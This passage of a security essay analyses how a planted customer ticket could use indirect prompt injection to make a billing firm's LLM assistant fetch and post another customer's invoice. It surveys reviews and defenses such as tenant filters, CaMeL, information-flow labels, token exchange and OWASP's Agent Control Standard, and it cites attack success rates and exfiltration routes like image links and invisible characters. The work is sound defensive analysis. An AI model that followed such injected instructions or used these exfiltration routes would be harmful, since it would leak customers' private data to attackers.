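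The next version may have changed this. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), released on September 1, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to 25 frameworks. The description names NIST, ISO, MITRE ATLAS and the EU AI Act "and others", so it is unclear whether the API list is now among the 25. The new source list is probably not the API list, because OWASP describes all 51 as GenAI vulnerabilities, although the new list would have ten entries, like a Top 10, if the three older lists kept their 41.

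The LLM list led more directly to API security in 2023, when it included Insecure Plugin Design, an entry on the add-ons through which models called other services. Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) explained that plugins often use web APIs and may therefore have the same access control problems, and told engineers to review the API list. In the 2025 edition, OWASP dropped this entry about the connection between a model and an API. Respan traces its content to two broader entries: Excessive Agency, which covers what a tool may do, and Supply Chain, which covers where the tool came from.

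Other sources do map risks across the two lists. The research organization RAND lists security controls for AI models that companies build into internal products. One control restricts the model's interface to authorized users, and RAND connects it with API1:2023 and Excessive Agency, among other risks. But this control wouldn't protect the billing firm, which already restricts its assistant to authorized support workers. B never uses the interface, and the worker who does is authorized. A mapping can put BOLA and Excessive Agency in the same row without addressing whose invoice the assistant may fetch.

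### Objections to the argument

Buyers and testers turn the lists into questionnaires and test categories, even though OWASP describes them as awareness documents. Invicti's *What’s missing from the OWASP API Security Top 10 2023* also says that the API list isn't a checklist in any conventional sense. A company that uses one of the lists as a test plan is therefore responsible for that choice, but establishing responsibility doesn't make the billing firm any safer.

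A more serious objection is that the LLM list already covers the missing step. In the 2025 entry on Excessive Agency, OWASP tells developers to put authorization in the downstream system rather than let the model decide what it may do. It also asks for "complete mediation", which means checking every request a tool makes against the security policy. *OWASP LLM01*, a repost of OWASP's prompt injection entry, recommends attack simulations that treat the model "as an untrusted user" to test trust boundaries and access controls. A reviewer who followed this advice at the billing firm would have the assistant request an invoice from outside the worker's 40 customers, see the API return it, and so find the flaw behind the theft of C's invoice using the LLM list alone.

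That reviewer might still miss a smaller theft. Limiting the assistant to the worker's rights would resolve the finding, but B could still get the invoices of other customers assigned to the same worker. To catch this, the reviewer has to check who will read the invoice as well as who requested it.

The last objection is that the attack needs every link in the path, so one good repair anywhere stops this theft. If the firm adds a tenant filter or removes the reply tool, the LLM reviewer doesn't need to know anything about the API. And if the owner of each of the four links independently repaired it half the time, all four would remain open in only one case out of 16.

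But the owners' decisions aren't independent. The assistant's developers may tolerate an occasional injection because they expect the API to protect the invoices. The API's developers may tolerate a broad service account because they expect the assistant to request only what its users need. Each team's mistaken trust in the other leaves both links open, so the true chance is higher than one in 16, though there is no data to estimate how much higher. A single repair may also leave another route open, as the tenant filter does.

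Despite the four premises, a thorough review based on the LLM list can find the main path if the reviewer is allowed to test what the API returns to the assistant. A review that checks only the model's answers, or tests the API only with customer logins, will miss it. What the reviewer is allowed to test probably matters more than the choice of list.

### A review that follows one request

The alternative is to choose a request, such as a worker's question about a bill, and follow it through every component that handles it. Reviewers first mark the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts of the system with different rights or reliability. At each boundary, they record whose identity accompanies the data and compare it with the one that should count. The record for the billing firm looks like this.

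| Crossing | What crosses | Identity that comes with it | Whose rights should count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to portal | A ticket | The customer's login | The customer's |
| Portal to vector store | The ticket's text | The customer's name, as a label | The customer's |
| Vector store to prompt | Five chunks | Labels that the search ignores | The worker's and those of the customer being served |
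| Model to tool code | An invoice number | None | The worker's and those of the customer being served |
| Tool code to billing API | The same number | The service account's | The worker's and those of the customer being served |
| Assistant to portal | A reply and a ticket number | The assistant's | The worker's and those of the customer who will read it |

The last two columns agree for the first two crossings and differ for the other four, so testing should concentrate on those four. Reviewers can fill in the table without an OWASP list, but they need people from the assistant's team, the API's team and the support department, because no single group is likely to know every entry.

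#### Marker records

Next, the reviewers create two test tenants and give each a few tickets and invoices with invented data. Every record contains a marker, a random string that occurs nowhere else. With twelve random letters, there are 26^12 possible markers, or about 10^17, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If one tenant's marker turns up in a prompt, tool call or reply that concerns the other tenant, the reviewers know which record crossed over without having to judge whether two similar complaints came from the same ticket.

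The tests should run once with the tenants assigned to different support workers and once with both assigned to the same worker. In the first case, a check on the worker's rights should stop the transfer. In the second, the worker is allowed to see both tenants' records, so only a check on the customer being served can stop it.

#### Tests with and without the model

Planting hostile tickets and checking whether the model follows them is unreliable as the only test. If the model follows one planted ticket in 500, 20 attempts have a 96% chance of all failing (0.998^20), and the reviewers may conclude that the path is closed. They would need about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

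They can avoid this by replacing the model with a short test program that writes whatever tool call they choose. This applies OWASP's advice to treat the model as an untrusted user. One attempt is enough, because the tool code and the billing API respond to an invoice number the same way whoever wrote it. Tests with the real model are still worthwhile, because they show how often an injection works and whether workers would notice. These tests can use tickets that ask for something harmless, such as repeating a marker in the answer.

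| Test | Result that a secure system should give | Result at the billing firm |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant's login requests the other tenant's invoice from the API | Refused | Refused |
| A worker serving one tenant searches for the other tenant's ticket | Not returned | Returned |
| The test program requests the other tenant's invoice | Refused | Returned |
| The test program posts one tenant's marker on the other's ticket | Refused | Posted |

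Only the request in the top row resembles the usual API test, and it is the only one that the firm passes.

The search test requires a record of the chunks that entered the prompt. AppSec Labs, a testing company, tells testers to check what the model received rather than what it answered. It lists a model's refusal to repeat something it demonstrably has as a warning sign. A tester could mistake the refusal for a pass, but the restricted text has already reached the prompt, and a differently worded request might extract it. AppSec Labs also asks for accounts with different levels of access.

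Reviewers should also check how the store enforces its access limits. Redfox Security's *What Is the First Thing You Would Test in a RAG Application* describes stores built on PostgreSQL, where row-level security can separate tenants, but an account with permission to bypass it can read every tenant's data. If the application uses such an account, only its own code separates the tenants. Redfox Security treats this as a finding even when no test has leaked anything.

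#### One request number

Finally, the reviewers check whether the firm's logs would have revealed the attack. Each component keeps its own log, and timestamps alone may not show which entries belong to the same request. The firm's workers make 2,000 searches a day, or about one every 14 seconds over an eight-hour day. If answering a question and sending a reply takes a minute, about four requests are in progress at any moment.

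The application can solve this by giving each question a number and passing it along with the search, every tool call, the API request and the reply. An investigator who looks up one number then sees that a worker asked about A, the assistant fetched C's invoice, and a reply went to B. The application has to generate the number, because if the model wrote it, text in a hostile ticket could change it. OWASP's *Input threats* recommends logging details such as the model's version and output, so that a company can reconstruct incidents across users, sessions and models. To test the logs, the reviewers can give a colleague those from one of their successful attacks and ask what happened.

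This kind of review takes more work than a test of the chat window. The testers need access to systems that belong to several teams, and the firm has to build the test program and possibly change its logging. Where it can, the firm should use a copy of the system with invented customers, because searching the live store might show testers real tickets. The copy must have the same permissions as the live system, or the results will mean little.

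### OWASP's testing guide and an older audit

OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* is much closer to a test plan than the Top 10 lists are. OWASP released version 1.0 in November 2025, according to Srivastava. The guide's tests follow a chapter on threat modeling, the systematic search for what could go wrong in a design. That chapter includes a section that maps OWASP's threats to a system's architecture. A team that starts there could produce something like the table of crossings above.

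HackerNoobTips' *OWASP AI Testing Guide v1* groups the tests that follow into application, model, infrastructure and data categories. The application category begins with separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection. These categories are convenient for organizing a manual, but a team that skips the threat model and assigns each one to a different tester could recreate the problem with the Top 10 lists. The guide also covers qualities besides security, such as fairness and reliability, so a team with limited time will have to choose among its tests, and it can base that choice on a threat model drawn from one complete request.

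An older review also followed the data. In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits examined Ask Astro, an open-source assistant that answered technical questions from documentation, forum threads and software bug reports. The company's *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* divides the application into two workflows, one that loads documents into the vector store and one that produces answers, and reports four findings.

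| Finding | Severity | Why it got that rating |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker posts a false thread just before the store copies it, then deletes the original | High | The store keeps the text, and forum moderators can't see it |
| Comments on a bug report can imitate a whole discussion, including the authors' names | Low | The source material remains publicly visible |
| A flaw in the vector store's software lets a query read a second collection of documents | Medium | It matters only if private documents are in the same database |
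| Prompt injection in the step that rewords questions | Low | It can run up costs but not change the answer |

The ratings for the last two findings depend on what each flaw connects to. A query that reads a second collection is harmless if there is nothing private to read, but serious if a company keeps its public and internal documents together. Prompt injection got a low rating because the reworded questions affected only the search for documents. The same rating would be a mistake for the billing assistant, where the model's output includes tool calls. Trail of Bits concludes that reviewers have to analyze every interface between components, and that the analysis depends on the particular system.

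Ask Astro joined retrieved documents into one stretch of text, so a comment that copied the format could look like a separate document from a trusted author. Similarly, although the billing firm's program attaches the correct customer name to each chunk, B might write text in a ticket that the model mistakes for another customer's label. This doesn't affect a tenant filter that uses the stored label, but it can defeat an instruction that tells the model to trust certain labels.

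The audit is evidence that following the data can reveal flaws that a test of the chat window would miss. It can't show that the method would catch the theft of an invoice, because Ask Astro served public information and had no customer records. Based on the audit, the billing firm could also test deletion by removing a marked ticket from the portal and searching the vector store for it again.

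## Where the path can be broken

After a review finds the path, the firm has to choose which weakness to fix. A permission filter or a record check works the same way whatever the model does. Model training and injection filters make a successful attack less likely, but they don't limit what it can take.

### At the store

A source check establishes who wrote a document before the ingestion program copies it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses a furniture shop's chatbot that searches only the shop's own documents. Those documents are unlikely to contain planted text, and if they do, the shop can presumably find out which employee wrote it.

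The billing firm can't exclude text written by outsiders, because its store is for customers' tickets, but it can at least make the labels reliable. The ingestion program should take the customer's name from the portal login, never from the ticket's text, and the portal should let customers comment only on their own tickets. The text may still be hostile, but a filter can then rely on the label.

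A permission filter that runs before the search keeps every chunk outside the permitted set out of the prompt, however closely its author matched it to the question, but the firm has to decide what that set is. If the filter admits tickets from all 40 of a worker's customers, company B's planted ticket is a candidate in every search by the one worker who serves B, or about 20 of the firm's 2,000 daily searches. If the filter admits only tickets from the customer whose ticket is open, the planted ticket is a candidate only in searches about B, which average one every two days.

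The narrower filter prevents workers from seeing the solutions their colleagues found for other customers. Staff could write up solved problems, without customer details, in a separate collection open to every search, but this would take time. The firm also has to keep permissions current. If each chunk's label names the responsible worker, the label becomes wrong when the customer moves to a colleague. It is safer to label chunks with the customer alone and look up the worker's assignments at search time.

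Neither version of the filter helps when a worker asks about B's own ticket.

### At the model

Training models to resist injection and adding injection detectors are the easiest defenses to adopt, because the firm doesn't have to redesign anything. They lower the success rate of injections, but not to zero. In some tests of newer models, the rate was well under 1% per attempt.

These defenses often do much worse against attackers who adapt than their published results suggest. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which researchers tailored attacks to each of twelve published defenses. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although the original evaluations of most of these defenses had found almost no successful attacks. An injection can also manipulate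 a detector that is itself a language model.

Detectors also take staff time and computing power to run. A detector strict enough to catch a polite instruction to look up an invoice will also stop some ordinary complaints, which a person then has to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 41 defenses of all kinds. Of these, 33 need computing power beyond the agent's own, and 18 of those 33 rely heavily on an additional language model.

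### Between the model and its tools

A firm can also assume the model will sometimes follow instructions in a hostile ticket, and design the application so that doing so causes little harm. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six design patterns that follow this rule to different degrees.

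| Pattern | How it would work at the billing firm | What a hostile ticket could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks one of a few fixed commands and never sees the result | Nothing, but the model can't explain a bill |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any ticket | Change the invoice number or the reply's text |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each ticket and may return only a number or a yes or no | Give a wrong answer for that ticket |
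| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the tickets | Corrupt a value that the planner passes on unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program that handles the tickets | Corrupt the data in the program |
| Context minimization | The application deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Act through the retrieved text, since the pattern is meant for hostile users |

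#### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known system of this type. It combines the dual LLM and code-then-execute patterns. Suppose a worker asks the assistant to tell the customer on ticket 7731 why the bill went up:

1. The planning model reads the worker's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program that reads ticket 7731, extracts the invoice number, fetches the invoice, drafts an explanation and posts it on ticket 7731.
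2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For the extraction and the draft, it calls a quarantined model, which reads the ticket but has no tools.
3. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper on a successor, explains.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the firm's policy for that tool and refuses the call if they conflict.

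A hostile ticket can't add a tool call, because the program already exists when the quarantined model reads the ticket. But the program still gets the invoice number from the ticket. If the open ticket is B's own, B can write 20419 in place of its own invoice number, without any injection. The program then fetches that invoice and posts the explanation on B's ticket, as planned. The tags can prevent this only if the firm has recorded who may read invoice 20419 and written a policy that uses the record. A record check in the API would need the same ownership data.

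Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Under attack, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it is designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) give the completion rate as 67%, possibly from an earlier version of the work. They also expect the policies to be hard to maintain, because every tool needs its own, and a company with hundreds of APIs could end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules.

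#### CaMeL with several agents

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that CaMeL has a gap when one agent calls another. In their example, a coordinating agent gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The database agent and the coordinator handle it safely as data, but the coordinator then pastes the summary, with the instruction in it, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

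The fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent a separate channel for data and keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model in each setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
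| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Usefulness fell more than in the original AgentDojo result. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

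CaMeL would give a firm with a strong model a guarantee that holds whatever wording an attacker finds, but the firm's task completion rate would fall by 13.4 points. That seems a large loss to prevent attacks that succeeded at most 1.5% of the time, though the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's zero may reflect the particular attacks tested. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the results don't show how well it would stop B's substituted invoice number.

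#### Labels for permitted readers

Microsoft researchers developed a related system, FIDES, which labels data by trust and confidentiality. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports a "modest loss in utility" for it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, Prudentia. One of its rules lets a tool send data out only if every recipient may read that data. When the model combines several texts, only people who may read all of them may read the result.

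At the billing firm, company A and the staff may read A's ticket, and company C and the staff may read C's invoice. For a reply based on both, the permitted readers are

{A, staff} ∩ {C, staff} = {staff},

so the application can't post it for any customer. This rule stops the theft of C's invoice. But if the prompt contains five customers' tickets, the default is to treat all five as sources of whatever the model writes. The rule then blocks an honest reply to A as well. With a tenant filter, the prompt contains only A's tickets, and A can get an answer.

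When a call breaks a rule, the agent can ask a person to approve it. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking anyone, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential action. Prudentia also lets a person vouch for a document once instead of approving each step that follows from it, so an email with ten legitimate chores needs one approval instead of ten. Vouching would be risky for the billing firm, because B's ticket begins like an ordinary complaint, and a worker who vouches for it also vouches for the instructions further down.

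#### What a proof can guarantee

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a security guarantee for agents that fix their plan in advance. If a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, an injection that makes a single tool call can't leak anything that the agent's own task wouldn't reveal. Revoking the tools later leaves a gap in which the injected call can succeed.

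In its current form, the billing assistant can't use this defense because it has to read a ticket before replying. It also chooses each tool call as it goes, and Dongol's proof excludes such agents because they have no fixed plan to compare with. To use the defense, the firm would have to rebuild the assistant and then find another way to send replies.

Requiring the worker's approval is one way to break the path, but Dongol shows that its effectiveness depends on what the approval covers. If the worker approves "one reply", an injected call can use up that approval to send something else. If the approval covers the exact text and recipient, an injected reply fails unless it is identical to the approved one. The worker still has to read each reply properly, which becomes less likely after reading many in a day.

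#### Rules for existing agents

Other systems, such as Progent, check tool calls without changing the agent. Progent compares each call with a set of rules, which a language model writes and updates by default. Narisetty and colleagues tested it on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task. An attack written to deceive the rule-writing model succeeded no more often, at 2.6%. Narisetty and colleagues call this one small data point, since the model was weak and they tried only one kind of adaptive attack. Their company sells tools of this type.

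The survey of 41 defenses found that most can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. Explaining the bill on ticket 7731 is one such task, because the agent has to get the invoice number from the ticket. The firm could avoid part of the problem by having customers choose the invoice from a list when they file a ticket. The portal would then store the number in a separate field, and no model would have to extract it from the text.

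### At the API

The simplest repair at this link is to stop the model from choosing the record. `get_invoice` could take no invoice number and return the invoice recorded with the open ticket, much as Quarkslab's repaired medical tool always returns the logged-in patient's history. If the worker needs older invoices, the tool can list only those of the ticket's customer and let the model select one by its position in the list. A hijacked model might then fetch an invoice from the wrong month, but it could not fetch another company's invoice.

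The firm still needs an authorization check on every record, because other programs use the same API and some tools need an identifier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a shop's chatbot could ask users for their credentials before showing them an order, or that the application could block access to other users' data for the whole session. At the billing firm, the worker has already logged in, so the assistant can pass on the worker's identity.

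#### Token exchange

The usual way to pass on an identity is token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as a standard for the OAuth 2.0 authorization system in 2020. A token in this sense is a signed digital pass with an expiry time, unlike the word fragments that a language model processes. Suppose an injected ticket has made the model ask for C's invoice, number 31077:

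1. The worker logged in that morning, and the firm's login server gave the assistant's application a token. It names the worker and is valid only for the assistant.
2. The model writes `get_invoice(31077)`. The tool code sends the worker's token to the login server, together with proof of the application's own identity, and asks for a token for the billing API.
3. The login server checks the worker's token and whether the assistant may act for workers at this API. It then issues a new token that names the worker as the person served and the assistant as the program acting for them. The token expires after a few minutes and permits only reading invoices.
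4. The tool code sends the invoice request to the billing API with the new token.
5. The API verifies the token and looks up who owns invoice 31077. C isn't among the worker's 40 customers, so the API refuses and records both names in its log.

The model never receives either token, so a hostile ticket can't change the name in them. The tool code shouldn't forward the worker's original token, because services would then have to accept tokens meant for other services, and any program that received one could reuse it elsewhere.

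Token exchange gives the API the worker's name but doesn't check records, so the API's developers still have to write the comparison in step 5. The firm also has to remove the service account's old access, or any tool that still uses the account will bypass these controls. Each exchange adds a short delay, though the application can reuse a token until it expires. Jobs that run overnight have no logged-in worker, so the firm has to give them narrow permissions of their own.

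#### The reach of one hijacked session

The worker's identity restricts access much more than the service account does, and the firm can restrict it further by tying access to the task. When a worker opens ticket 7731, the application looks up the ticket's owner in the portal's records and has the login server put A's name in the token. The API then refuses all invoices that aren't A's, even those the worker could open in another session.

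| What limits the session | Customers whose invoices it can read | Share of all customers |
|---|---|---|
| The service account's rights | 4,000 | 100% |
| The worker's delegated identity | 40 | 1% |
| The open ticket | 1 | 0.025% |

These numbers apply to a single session, but a planted ticket can affect many sessions. With delegated identity but no filter on the search, B's ticket can turn up in the sessions of all 100 workers. Each worker's session exposes a different 40 customers, so together they expose all 4,000. B needs far more successes to collect everything, which gives the firm more time to notice, but B could eventually reach any customer. The same is true if access follows the open ticket and B can still receive replies meant for others.

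Tying access to a ticket slows some legitimate work. A worker comparing two customers' bills has to open a ticket for each, and a corporate group with several accounts would need a special rule.

### At the exit

The firm can also remove the ticket number from `reply_to_ticket` and post every reply on the ticket the worker has open. The table shows what B could gain from an injection under each combination of controls if the search still covers the whole store.

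| Controls | While A's ticket is open | While B's own ticket is open |
|---|---|---|
| Service account, replies to any ticket | Any customer's invoices | Any customer's invoices |
| Worker's identity for invoices, replies to any ticket | Invoices of the worker's 40 customers | Invoices of the worker's other 39 customers |
| Invoices tied to the open ticket, replies to any ticket | A's invoices | Only B's own |
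| Invoices and replies both tied to the open ticket | Nothing through a reply | Only B's own |

One leak remains in the last row, because an unfiltered search still puts other customers' tickets in the prompt when B's own ticket is open, and the reply to B can quote them. To close the path, the firm has to limit the search, the invoice request and the reply to the same customer, and take that customer's name from the portal's records each time.

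Data can also leave in the address of a link or an image. The firm can use a content security policy to block images from outside addresses, or the application can display all links and images in the model's output as plain text. Workers lose convenient links and screenshots, which matters little for a billing assistant. A list of approved addresses is weaker, and EchoLeak got past Microsoft's. An approved site that fetches other pages on request can carry data to an attacker, and a content security policy that only restricts images doesn't stop a person from clicking a link.

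An injected model can also hide data in a message to an approved recipient by encoding it in invisible characters, a method Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss for email assistants. The application should remove these characters before it shows the worker a reply for approval.

### The odds over many queries

The difference between lowering a rate and removing a possibility grows with the number of queries. The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a search returns the planted ticket half the time, and the model obeys it one time in ten. Each query then succeeds with a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%. If the queries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 60 is

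1 − (1 − 0.05)^60 = 95%.

| Change | Chance per query | Chance within 60 queries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% |
| The model obeys half as often | 2.5% | 78% |
| The API refuses records outside the worker's rights | 0 for those records | 0 for those records |

B still succeeds more often than not when the model follows the ticket's instructions half as often, even though that reduction would be a considerable improvement in a safety report. To reduce B's chance of success within 60 queries to 5% through training alone, the firm would need a model that follows the instructions in about one of every 585 readings. Some current models may be that good against an average attack. The zero in the last row doesn't depend on the model, but it assumes that the check has no bugs and that no other route leads to the same records.

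Real queries aren't independent. The same model reads the same ticket each time, often beside similar questions, so wording that fails once will probably fail again. In the extreme case, one wording in ten always works and the other nine never do. A single ticket then has only about a 10% chance of success, even after 60 queries. B can raise the chance to about 65% by filing ten tickets with different wordings, if the wordings succeed or fail independently.

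Measurements lie between the two extremes. In coding tests that Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, a hundred would succeed 99% of the time.

### Data the victim may read

Even correctly programmed record checks block only data that the user has no right to see, and attackers often want data that the user is allowed to see. EchoLeak took data of this kind. If delegated identity were the only defense, B could still take A's invoices whenever one worker serves both companies.

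The firm can close this gap because its work comes in tickets, and each ticket has one customer. A general office assistant's work isn't divided this way. If a manager asks it what needs attention this morning, it has to read mail from strangers along with confidential plans, and nobody can say in advance which documents it will need. A rule about permitted readers can still stop the plans from going to a stranger. But people send internal information to outsiders every day, and someone has to approve each exception.

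Dongol's examples show how hard it is to define a leak in such cases. An assistant has permission to send its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected email makes it send the calendar, Dongol doesn't count this as a leak, because the attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting. It does count as a leak if the email also gets the assistant to include a password reset code. The distinction is sensible, but an agent whose task allows it to share a lot of information can meet this definition of security and still reveal much of that information to an attacker.

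Narisetty and colleagues consider the deepest open problem to be tasks in which outside text must lead to an action, such as adding an emailed meeting request to a calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user, who may be tired or in a hurry.

Most of these defenses also leave two smaller routes open. First, an injection can work through text alone, for example by making the assistant give its user a false summary, which CaMeL doesn't try to prevent. Second, data can leak through an agent's visible behavior. Tallam and Miller describe a program that reads a secret number and requests a web page that many times, so whoever runs the site can learn the number by counting the requests.

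### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Every agent product has its own way of connecting these checks to the agent's work. The Agent Control Standard (ACS) is an attempt to make those connections uniform. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates its first public version, 0.1.0, to May 27, 2026. In September, OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its GenAI Security Project. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes the standard's purpose as safety policies that work across different agent products.

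The main mechanism is a hook, a point at which the agent's software pauses and waits for a decision from a separate program called the Guardian Agent. When the model writes `get_invoice(31077)`, the software sends the call to the guardian, which can allow it, deny it, change it, refer it to a person or defer the decision. This is a suitable place for a rule about the worker's 40 customers, and the firm wouldn't have to rewrite each tool.

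Version 0.1.0 of the draft *Agent Control Standard* requires every conforming product to have hooks for tool calls, their results and the agent's answers. It only recommends a hook for document retrieval, so a product could conform without letting the guardian see which tickets enter the prompt. Records of where each piece of data came from belong to an optional part of the standard. The draft says this part is necessary for rules like those of CaMeL and FIDES, so a buyer who wants such rules should ask for it by name.

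ACS provides a place for a record check but not the check itself. The guardian can refuse invoice 31077 only if the firm supplies the invoice's owner and whom the worker serves. The worker's name again has to come from the login session. If a product doesn't call the guardian for one of its tools, that tool is unprotected.

There is little evidence so far that the standard is in use. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, helped found it and says it is adopting it across its platform. Neither Fogel nor OWASP's announcement names a customer that runs it or reports a test against attacks. The 0.1.0 draft already defines decisions to deny and modify actions, but the roadmap in one copy of the project's repository, also titled *Agent Control Standard*, doesn't schedule support for them in MCP until a third major version. That copy may be out of date.

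Microsoft has a separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Specification, which defines eight checkpoints and a slightly different set of decisions. A supplier that claims to support "ACS" could mean either one.
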